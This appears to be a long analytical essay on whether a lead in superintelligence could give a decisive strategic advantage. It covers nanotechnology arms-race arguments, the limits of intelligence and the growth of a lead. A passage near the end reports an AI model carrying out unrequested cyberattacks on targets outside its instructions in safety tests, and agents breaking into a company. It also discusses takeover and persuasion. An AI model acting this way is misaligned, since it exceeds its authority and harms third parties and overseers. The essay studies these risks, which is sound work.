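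The nanotechnology argument already contains nearly all of the AI version, including the recommendation. Aschenbrenner's case for keeping democracies ahead in superintelligence has much the same structure, with China in place of the Soviet Union.

The choice of rival can quickly become outdated. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*, describes a scenario in which Japan builds the first molecular manipulator, followed by Europe and then the United States. Drexler co-founded the institute and co-wrote the book. All three powers are at peace and more or less allied, but trade quarrels lead each to keep its research secret. Military strategists then run war games and find more and more ways in which a technologically superior power could safely strike first. Defences look possible in principle but not in time, and the scenario ends with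 neither the negotiators nor the weapons developers clearly ahead. It doesn't require a hostile government, because governments respond to what others could do rather than what they intend.

### Gubrud on rivalry between equals

Gubrud, a physicist then at the University of Maryland, developed that fear into an argument about stability. His paper contains one of the earliest known uses of the term "artificial general intelligence". He defined its advanced form as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not need to be conscious, but they had to be able to do work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

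He cared about automation because he believed that people, more than materials, had limited the scale of weapons production during the Cold War. Workers get tired, make mistakes and go home, and they resist "being herded into senseless wars". A government with a fully automated war machine could order it into action "without delay or resistance".

Replication makes the timing of such an order critical. Gubrud assumed that a replicator might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes and pointed out that each lost generation means roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in forces. At that rate, a country that starts its build-up an hour after a rival with equal technology is four generations behind and outnumbered 16 to 1. After a three-hour delay, the ratio is 4,096 to 1. Gubrud thought that even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a successful first strike.

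These ratios last only while both sides are still doubling. Once the early starter has used up its matter and energy, perhaps within hours, the latecomer begins to catch up and the balance depends on who has more resources. But a government cannot count on surviving until then, so it has a strong reason to start building as soon as it suspects its rival might.

Gubrud described a second kind of instability, in places nobody owns, such as the open ocean and near-Earth orbit. Rival forces there would consist of vast numbers of small machines mixed together at close range. An attacker could strike everywhere simultaneously, while the victim's order to fire back could spread no faster than light. As both sides added machines, the distance between enemies would shrink and a surprise attack would bring a greater advantage. Swarms of tiny sensors would also expose submarines, which had steadied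 the nuclear balance because nobody could find them.

None of this requires one side to be far ahead, and Gubrud thought it unlikely that any side would be. Scientists all over the world were working on the underlying chemistry, biotechnology and electronics, and he expected the industry to develop in several countries at once. He also argued that the earlier a country wants to succeed, the more steeply the cost rises. The United States might spend an enormous sum to succeed a few years early, only for countries that could never afford such a programme to succeed soon afterwards for much less.

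A country that won the race would have "at most a few years" to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented the rise of a competitor. During those years nuclear weapons would still deter it, because early nanosystems would be too crude to disarm a nuclear state reliably. The threatened state could also enlarge its arsenal or hide it better. Gubrud estimated that any of the larger nuclear powers could reach tens of thousands of warheads within about a decade, using only conventional technology. He also doubted that the leaders of a democracy would dare to attack a large country that had not provoked them.

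Gubrud thought strategists habitually overlooked such responses. In their fantasies, the new weapon works perfectly, and the enemy behaves as expected, takes no simple precautions and never matches the technology. The American victory over Iraq in 1991 had encouraged this habit, although Iraq had no allies and its weapons were a generation behind. He pointed out that the war did not show what would happen between equals.

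Gubrud's objection is a good one, but it is in tension with his own arithmetic. If a three-hour delay can leave a country outnumbered four thousand to one, a year's lead in inventing the replicator ought to be overwhelming. Gubrud could answer that the first replicators would be slow and would need special vats and feedstocks, giving rivals time to catch up before the technology matured. But that assumes the leader would take years to refine its crude machines, and with Drexler's automated engineers it might take weeks. Gubrud recognized this danger himself. He worried most about nanotechnology that appeared together with advanced AI or after it, because deployment might then follow the breakthrough too quickly for anyone to control.

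He conceded that a country with a large enough lead could probably disarm all its rivals, perhaps with few casualties, but he didn't believe any country would get such a lead. Governments would still fear that one might, and he considered this fear the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. The prospect of a decisive strategic advantage could therefore do great harm even if no country ever gained one.

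Drexler and Gubrud agreed that a balance between rivals with this technology would not hold, yet they recommended opposite policies. Gubrud wanted governments to agree on arms control while they were still at peace, beginning with a ban on weapons in orbit, and eventually to form a single international security system. He was more hopeful about inspection than Drexler because he wanted inspectors to look for arms production rather than research. Nobody can be sure that no laboratory anywhere is close to a breakthrough, but inspectors on the spot could tell whether a country was building arms on a huge scale or preparing the facilities to do so. If a build-up takes a day, however, their warning may be of little use, and Gubrud admitted that a weak agreement would probably collapse in a serious crisis.

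He also thought that AI might produce "essentially the same dilemmas" if assemblers proved unworkable. An automated industrial economy can in principle reproduce itself, though far more slowly than molecular machines. This slower growth weakens the case for striking first, because if factories took a year to double, a rival that started a month late would be only about 6% behind.

### Could anyone build an assembler?

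Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of a new form of carbon, thought the machines were impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". A chemical reaction involves several atoms in a very small space. He argued that fingers made of atoms would be too fat for enough of them to fit into that space, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. The Foresight Institute, which was not a neutral party, said Smalley was trying to protect government funding after the computer scientist Bill Joy had written about the dangers of the technology in *Wired*, but Smalley's motive has no bearing on whether he was right about the chemistry.

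Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes bring molecules together without them, and an assembler would likewise hold a reactive molecule and press it against the right spot. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced their exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley granted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he said that enzymes work in water and that nobody can make steel or crystalline silicon that way. Drexler answered that his machines would work dry, under mechanical control. Smalley did not believe that pushing molecules together was enough to control how they react.

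Much of the dispute is about how strongly living cells support the case for assemblers. Ribosomes are excellent evidence that programmable molecular machines can exist, but much weaker evidence that such a machine could work in a vacuum and build diamond structures, the abilities that would make assemblers so powerful.

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, considered the question in a review of federal nanotechnology research. The review, *A Matter of Size* (2006), accepted molecular self-assembly, in which molecules join up without anything to place them, and noted that manufacturers use it every day to crystallise or polymerise materials. For more complex kinds of molecular manufacturing, the council concluded that reliability is "very difficult" to predict and that experiments to support a prediction did not seem to exist, as quoted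 in Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. It recommended doing such experiments. This conclusion was weaker than Smalley's "impossible", but it also meant that Drexler's calculations had never been tested.

Drexler had by then changed the design. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need replicators that can survive and copy themselves on their own. A factory of molecular machines fixed in place could make the parts for a second factory, and its machines could not escape or consume natural materials. This largely removes the danger of grey goo but leaves the strategic argument intact, because the number of factories could still double. Phoenix and Drexler considered military competition a greater concern than runaway replicators. Drexler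 later preferred the term "atomically precise manufacturing". *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications for space*, a review of his 2013 book *Radical Abundance* in The Space Review, describes the promise as much better products, made far more cheaply from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

### What arrived instead

The United States set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate federal research. The initiative defined nanotechnology as work on structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, whether or not anyone places the atoms individually. Politicians and researchers could therefore use the same word for different things. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that lawmakers who discussed the industry's potential had Drexler's molecular manufacturing in mind, while mainstream nanotechnology offered products such as stain-free trousers.

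Federal agencies have since spent more than $40 billion under the initiative. Nanoscale science has produced the fatty particles that carry the active ingredient of some Covid-19 vaccines, the quantum dots in television screens, and many catalysts and coatings. Some of these inventions have saved many lives, but manufacturers make them in bulk, using the kind of chemistry Smalley knew.

People can now place single atoms, though not in the way Drexler hoped. In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled the company's name in 35 xenon atoms using a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a needle fine enough to move atoms. The Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing uses the same kind of instrument to position phosphorus atoms in silicon, and in 2025 its researchers described an eleven-qubit quantum processor built this way. But the microscope is vastly larger than what it builds, works slowly,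 makes few kinds of structure and can't make another microscope.

Protein design has gone much better. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts the shapes of natural ones. In 2025 Baker and his colleagues reported new enzymes designed with the help of AI, as well as designed proteins that protected mice from snake-venom toxins. Drexler was right that engineers would learn to design proteins that fold as intended, which was the first step on his route, but the later steps are still missing. Designed proteins are soft molecules that mostly work in water, and living cells still make most of them. As of October 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated an assembler that can copy itself.

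Some supporters of molecular nanotechnology gave dates for its benefits. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s, a decade now more than half over, the technology would provide tools to combat poverty, clean up the environment and lengthen human life.

### Forecasting from what physics allows

Drexler called his method "exploratory engineering" and described it, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, as a study of "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than of what people will do by a certain date. His model was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed decades before anyone reached orbit that rockets could open up space. The method can give good reasons to think that a machine is possible, but it does not provide the tools to build it or the funding for the intermediate steps.

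Drexler's forecasts illustrate the problem. In 1986 he thought engineers could be as sure of building assemblers through protein design as their predecessors had been of reaching the Moon by rocket. He wrote that genuine AI would require new science, which placed it "beyond firm projection". Forty years later, AI has advanced enormously, but no one has built an assembler. One likely reason is that AI developers could sell products along the way. Gubrud had warned that unless a compelling threat loosened government budgets, nanotechnology research would have to pay its way with immediate results.

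This kind of strategic analysis describes what governments would do if they had a certain machine, so it can be correct even if the machine is never built. Gubrud's point about rivals responding to one another is as good now as it was in 1997, but he could not have inferred from it whether or when assemblers would exist.

Molecular nanotechnology has not arrived on schedule, but this is only limited evidence against the AI version of the argument, because AI systems already exist and are improving quickly. It is stronger evidence against the claim that a superintelligence would win by inventing molecular nanotechnology, or some equally powerful machine that nobody has built. Anyone who makes that claim still has to explain how the AI would complete the experiments and develop the intermediate tools that have held people up for forty years.

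## How much superior intelligence could achieve

Supporters of the strategic argument expect a superintelligence to build machines that human engineers have been unable to build, such as Drexler's assembler. They are making the claim of reach, that a superintelligence could achieve nearly everything physics allows. This claim is stronger than it looks, because a superintelligence could cure most diseases and double the world's harvests and still fall far short of it.

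### Superpowers and gods

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six tasks at which a machine might far outdo everyone else: raising its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic production. He calls the ability to excel at any of them a "superpower". One superpower can make up for the lack of another. A machine that was poor at chemistry but very persuasive could talk chemists into helping it, and one that could raise its own intelligence might in time acquire the other five. Finding an obstacle to one superpower therefore does not show that a machine could not succeed by using another.

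But Bostrom defines the superpowers by their results, so naming them doesn't show that any amount of intelligence would produce them.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, though nobody can say in advance what it would invent. They compare this to playing the best chess program, whose moves a person can't predict but whose victory they can. They expect the worst surprises in subjects that people understand poorly, such as biology and the human mind. This is a fair answer to critics who demand a blueprint. But chess players start with equal pieces, and even the best program can't beat a beginner if it has only a king. The argument doesn't establish what resources a superintelligence would start with.

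In an essay for *Isonomia Quarterly*, Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh (2024) write that a superintelligence would have powers traditionally ascribed to gods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the essay among works which argue that whoever reached superintelligence first could take over the world.

Taken literally, "god-like" is a lower standard than it seems. In old stories, gods fly, hear voices from the other side of the world, restore sight to the blind and destroy cities from the sky. People already do all of these things, and their technology is still far from the limits of physics. Other divine powers, such as making matter out of nothing, are beyond any machine. Gods also tend to get results by willing them, while a superintelligence would need tools, materials and time.

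Numerical forecasts are more modest. Rendall and colleagues describe a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI experts to suppose that AI already outperformed humans on most tasks. More than half gave at least a 50% chance that technological development would then become more than ten times faster within five years. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues also quote, think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely", though they don't rule out much more. The last hundred years took the world from biplanes to hydrogen bombs and space stations, so a lead of that size might well be enough for dominance, but those years did not bring anyone close to technological maturity. Someone can therefore accept these forecasts, and worry about them a great deal, while rejecting the claim of reach.

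### Humans and gorillas

Human brains are about three times the size of gorillas', and gorillas now survive largely where humans let them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this "the gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of frogs or fieldmice.

The comparison is good evidence that a difference in mental ability can become an enormous difference in power. It also shows that the stronger party can do harm without being hostile, since people cleared the forests for timber and farmland rather than to harm gorillas. And it supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point about surprise, because no gorilla could have worked out what a rifle was.

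The human example is much weaker evidence about what further intelligence would bring. Suppose tripling the size of the brain multiplied a species' power a million times. The next tripling might do the same, or it might only double the species' power, and we cannot tell which from one example. When humans learned to talk and to pass on what they knew, they may have crossed a threshold that a species can cross only once.

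Human history also complicates the comparison. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people hunted and gathered with stone tools. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses this history to distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from ancient people, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to knowledge and tools. They conclude that governments and companies should worry less about how intelligent AI becomes than about how much power people give it.

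Supporters of reach can also use this history to support their case. If accumulated knowledge made humans powerful, an AI trained on much of what humans have written would have that knowledge from the start. It could also make thousands of copies of itself that could share each discovery within seconds. But it would start without the mines, factories and laboratories that people have built over the same centuries, and would have to build, buy or seize them.

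### What more intelligence cannot supply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, framed the problem better in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" and what would run short once intelligence was plentiful. In economics, the marginal return to labour or land is the extra output from one more unit when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots.

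Physical law limits what superior intelligence could achieve. Reach already allows for this, but the limit matters because of how much room for improvement it leaves. A heat engine that takes in steam at 600°C and releases heat at 25°C cannot turn more than about 66% of the heat into work, and the best steam power stations already manage nearly 50%. A perfect engineer could therefore get at most about 40% more electricity from the same heat. A superintelligence might do better by replacing steam with another source of power, but that source would have a limit too. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Common Dreams, but in some fields physical law leaves no room to be even twice as capable.

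Some problems also need too much computation. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes the work of proving that no shorter route existed. By June, researchers knew that a better route could save at most 69 units out of 855,597, less than a hundredth of one per cent. Closing that gap took until May 2004, and the full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor. The March 2003 route would already have been good enough for a delivery company.

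Computational hardness therefore matters most where an almost correct answer is worthless. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a key with one wrong digit doesn't work. A computer that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all, so an attacker would need a shortcut. Nobody has proved that shortcuts don't exist, because mathematicians still haven't settled P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

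AI may already have found one shortcut. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Anthropic has also claimed a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, nobody had independently validated OpenAI's proof when the company announced it. The specialists who agreed to examine it, including two who had helped formulate the hypothesis, warned that their participation did not certify the proof.

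Even a correct refutation would leave P versus NP open, and an algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be too slow to be useful. Suppose an algorithm takes 2^√n steps to solve a problem of size *n*. When *n* is 10,000, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

Elsewhere, AI has confirmed a limit. In November, Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computers. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) explains that, according to the result, quantum computers do not automatically give an exponential speed-up on problems that lack a suitable mathematical structure. The proof has been checked by computer but not peer-reviewed.

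Chaotic systems, such as the weather, magnify small errors until a forecast is worthless. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or twenty days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only twenty more. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the problem is worse than this, because errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones. Amodei expects even a very powerful AI to predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. How much this matters depends on the purpose. A farmer can't find out in March whether it will rain on a particular day in July, but a builder doesn't need a forecast to put up a roof that works in any weather.

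Experiments take time, however clever the experimenter. Amodei points out that biological processes in cells and animals happen at their own speed. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so a study that follows mice until they die to see whether a drug extends their lives takes about that long.

In other subjects, a lack of data limits progress. Particle physicists have invented many ingenious theories, but Amodei observes that they cannot choose between them because accelerators have produced too little evidence. A superintelligence could propose more theories and might notice something in the existing data that people had missed, but it could not extract measurements that nobody had made.

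Materials can also run short. The easiest form of nuclear fusion burns tritium, a kind of hydrogen that is very rare in nature. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kg in a year of continuous operation, and the world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms. Designers plan to make tritium from lithium inside the plant. Ingenuity like this can make a severe shortage milder, but someone still has to mine the lithium and build the plant.

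Human institutions also slow change. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but were held back by regulation or fear. This limit is probably the least reliable, because a government can exempt its own projects from the rules and an AI that had escaped human control would not follow them.

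### What instant thinking would save

Suppose a research project takes ten years, of which eight go on thinking and two on experiments. If *p* is the share of the time spent thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This formula is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. With *p* at 0.8, infinitely fast thinking removes eight years and leaves the two years of experiments. The project then runs five times faster, and greater intelligence can speed it up further only by shortening the experiments or making some of them unnecessary. The table shows how the two kinds of saving combine.

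| Speed of thinking | Experiments take as long as before | Experiments take half the time | Experiments take a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1× | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 10 times faster | 3.6× | 5.6× | 10× |
| 100 times faster | 4.8× | 9.3× | 36× |
| Instant | 5× | 10× | 50× |

Suppose a project takes people eight years of thinking and two years of experiments. If the experiments take as long as before, thinking instantly rather than a hundred times faster saves only about a month. Speeding up only the experiments also helps little, because people would still need eight years to think. To finish the project a hundred times faster, thinking would have to be instant and the experiments would have to take about five weeks.

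In some projects, thinking already takes up only a tiny part of the total time. Moderna and its partners settled on the genetic sequence of their Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Designing it instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months.

That example makes the sceptics' case look slightly stronger than it is. A superintelligence might have shortened the decades that scientists spent learning how to make such vaccines, and it might also have designed quicker trials. The division between thinking and experiment is not fixed, because a good enough thinker can often find a way to do fewer experiments.

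### Fewer, faster and simultaneous experiments

Greater intelligence can eliminate unnecessary experiments, but it cannot replace the information that the necessary ones provide. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 blood samples is contaminated. Testing them one at a time could take up to 999 tests. A cleverer technician numbers the samples from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits. For each digit, she mixes a drop from every sample whose number has a 1 in that place. She then tests the ten mixtures in a single round. Reading each positive result as a 1 and each negative result as a 0 gives her the number of the contaminated sample. Nobody could guarantee an answer with nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 samples.

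Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold, a protein-prediction system, quickly predicts many structures that would once have taken months or years of laboratory work to determine. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over the previous half-century. Without such data, a simulation has to start from known physical laws, which may require too much computation or, in chaotic systems, produce unreliable predictions.

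Working in parallel saves time if the tasks don't depend on one another. If the two years of experiments in the worked example consist of eight three-month rounds, and four can run at the same time, the experiments take six months. With instant thinking, the project would then run twenty times faster. If each round depends on the result of the one before, extra laboratories don't save any time.

Robots could staff those laboratories, and perhaps build them. They would work through the night and make fewer mistakes than tired technicians, but many human cells in culture would still take about a day to divide.

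Amodei accepts that these limits would constrain AI heavily at first, but he expects all of them except the laws of physics to loosen as AI finds ways around them. He predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Under the 80:20 assumption, that tenfold gain would require experiments to take no more than half as long as they do now, which is ambitious but not absurd. Amodei's company sells AI, so he has an interest in a high estimate. Even so, he stops well short of claiming that AI would soon achieve everything physics allows.

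### What AI did in 2026

No AI system in 2026 is a superintelligence. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says current systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. But their record can show where extra intelligence produces results quickly and where it doesn't.

AI has had its best results where a computer can check the answer. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces a comment in which Yudkowsky expects current methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. If ideas can be tested quickly, an AI can be wrong most of the time and still find a good one. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's ideas is good. If a computer can check each idea in a second, finding the good one takes less than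 three hours. If each check takes a month in a laboratory, checking all 10,000 takes more than 800 years, or about eight years with a hundred laboratories.

Mathematics has the best tests. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof, so news reports that still describe it as unverified are out of date. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement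 of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using several checkers helps because a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another written in a different language.

The certificate does not cover Alpöge's claim to have also proved the broader generalised Riemann hypothesis, since the communities' statement is about the classical one. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, as of December, no journal had published a complete human-readable account, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

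The achievement is evidence that AI can outdo the best human thinkers at something very hard. In Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, the mathematician Brian Conrey said, "I don't think any human was about to find this." The achievement also shows how quickly statements about what AI cannot do become outdated. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude improved a related result but could not resolve the hypothesis itself. Claude did not work alone, since Alpöge chose the approach. By his account in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps.

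OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is less settled. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof, produced by an unreleased system, that the equations can break down in finite time. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution. In late November, mathematicians thought the proof was probably right but had not fully vetted it.

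A separate paper by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claims that the breakdown can happen even when nothing pushes the fluid from outside. When Hindustan Times covered the paper in November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

OpenAI's account of its own work is useful evidence about parallel thinking. At the start of September, the company set its model to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), up to 10,000 copies worked at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the six. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped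 to improve its models, so it is hard to tell how much of the result came from those 88 hours.

A great proof may also have little practical effect. In October OpenAI announced that its AI had proved the mathematical soundness of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. A committee of five physicists accepted the result in November, although the AI's 1,147-page written proof remained private. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicist Edward Witten called the result a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions matched their experiments.

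Extra intelligence should help most in mathematics, because mathematics needs no laboratory, raw materials or permission. Majid Rafizadeh, a political scientist writing in Arab News, was therefore too quick to take the Navier–Stokes result as an early sign of what self-improving AI could make possible across science.

Network attacks come closest to mathematics, because software responds at once and an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its instructions, The Next Web reported in September 2026. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. Simulated targets may be easier than real ones, but OpenAI's agents had already broken into a real company, Hugging Face, in July.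 These results are strong evidence of a dangerous skill, but they are weak evidence of how much superior intelligence could achieve, since someone who breaks into a computer can steal inventions without inventing anything.

Persuasion is harder to test, but the results have still been striking. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation result is some evidence against that prediction, though giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests. Study participants are also easier to persuade than a minister whose advisers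 can warn her.

Laboratory biology has produced the least impressive results, though the evidence is also the oldest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the internet and others with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could also explain those differences.

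That trial used models from mid-2025, and as of October 2026 nobody had published a comparable trial with newer ones. The trial also tested whether advice could make up for inexperience, which is a different problem from inventing new technology. A better test of what superior intelligence could achieve would be to give an AI control of a well-equipped laboratory with skilled staff or robots, and measure how many experiments it needed to discover something that human scientists had not.

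## How an early lead could widen or disappear

A country or company that develops very powerful AI has an advantage only until its rivals develop AI that is just as good. The strategic argument's third premise is that rivals would fall further behind instead of catching up. Bostrom supports this premise by comparing the length of the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence with the length of the leading project's head start over the next one.

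Suppose the runner-up is six months behind. If the transition takes a week, the leader will have the world's only superintelligence for about six months. If it takes ten years, both projects will be in the middle of it together, along with any others that started within a few years, and the leader may never have anything its rivals can't soon match.

Bostrom expected the transition to be fairly quick. In his model, the speed of improvement is the effort and skill that go into improving a system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Beyond a "crossover" point the AI supplies most of it, so each improvement also adds to the effort behind the next. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from KatjaGrace's reading group, explains that he also expected the difficulty to fall. The post's author called this one of the most controversial arguments in Bostrom's book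 and did not think it held.

Bostrom also thought the leader might win even if the transition were not very fast. He expected exponential growth after the crossover, which can turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability.

### What a four-month lead is worth

If two developers' AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the leader's AI is more capable than the follower's by a factor of

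2^(lead / doubling time)

The lead here is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If the lead is four months and capability doubles every four months, the leader's AI is twice as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead amounts to 8.7 doublings, and the leader's AI is about 400 times as capable.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month | Every 2 weeks |
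|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 | about 400 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 | about 70 million |

The research group METR estimates an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes successfully half the time. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) puts the doubling time of this measure at roughly four months. An intelligence explosion might shorten the doubling time to two weeks, but nobody has observed this.

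The ratios in this table grow from left to right only because both developers are moving faster, not because the leader gains time on its rival. For the same reason, catching up becomes more valuable as progress accelerates. A follower that cuts a four-month lead to one month reduces the ratio from 2 to 1.19 when capability doubles every four months, and from about 400 to about 4.5 when it doubles every two weeks.

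The size of a capability ratio depends partly on the scale used, so a ratio of 400 does not mean 400 times the power. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) illustrates this with chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Elo ratings are essentially logarithms of players' odds of winning, so the same chess programs can appear to improve steadily in Elo and exponentially in odds. A player whose odds are 400 times as good is about 1,040 Elo points ahead.

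Ord also discusses the average time a system runs before making a mistake, which resembles METR's time horizon. The same lead on this measure can have very different practical value depending on the job. Suppose the follower's AI averages one mistake an hour and the leader's averages one every 400 hours. On a ten-minute job, the follower's AI succeeds about 85% of the time and the leader's almost always, so a customer might not pay much extra for the better one. On a forty-hour job that a single mistake would ruin, the leader's AI succeeds about 90% of the time and the follower's almost never.

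Even a large advantage on long jobs brings dominance only if the leader can turn it into something rivals cannot resist. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests checking what materials a proposed route to dominance needs, how long it takes and how opponents could counter it. A cyberweapon needs only a computer, but a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a leader one month ahead may not have time to produce.

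### When AI research feeds on itself

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. If AI does the research that improves AI, the doubling time may shrink as the technology improves. Recent work on this possibility mostly starts from a model of invention that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Ord's notation, technology *A* grows at the proportional rate

g = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the level of technology, *A*, rises. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, progress is half as fast once *A* has quadrupled.

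With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that *A* measures how much AI labour a given amount of computing power can supply. Then *L* equals *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing power, and the growth rate becomes

g = δ · C^λ · A^(λ − β)

If computing power stays constant, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, because the extra research labour from each improvement more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next one. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential. If β is greater, growth slows even though AI does all the research.

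The table shows how much difference a small change in β makes. In every case, the first doubling of *A* takes four months, λ is 0.6, and the follower is on the same path four months behind.

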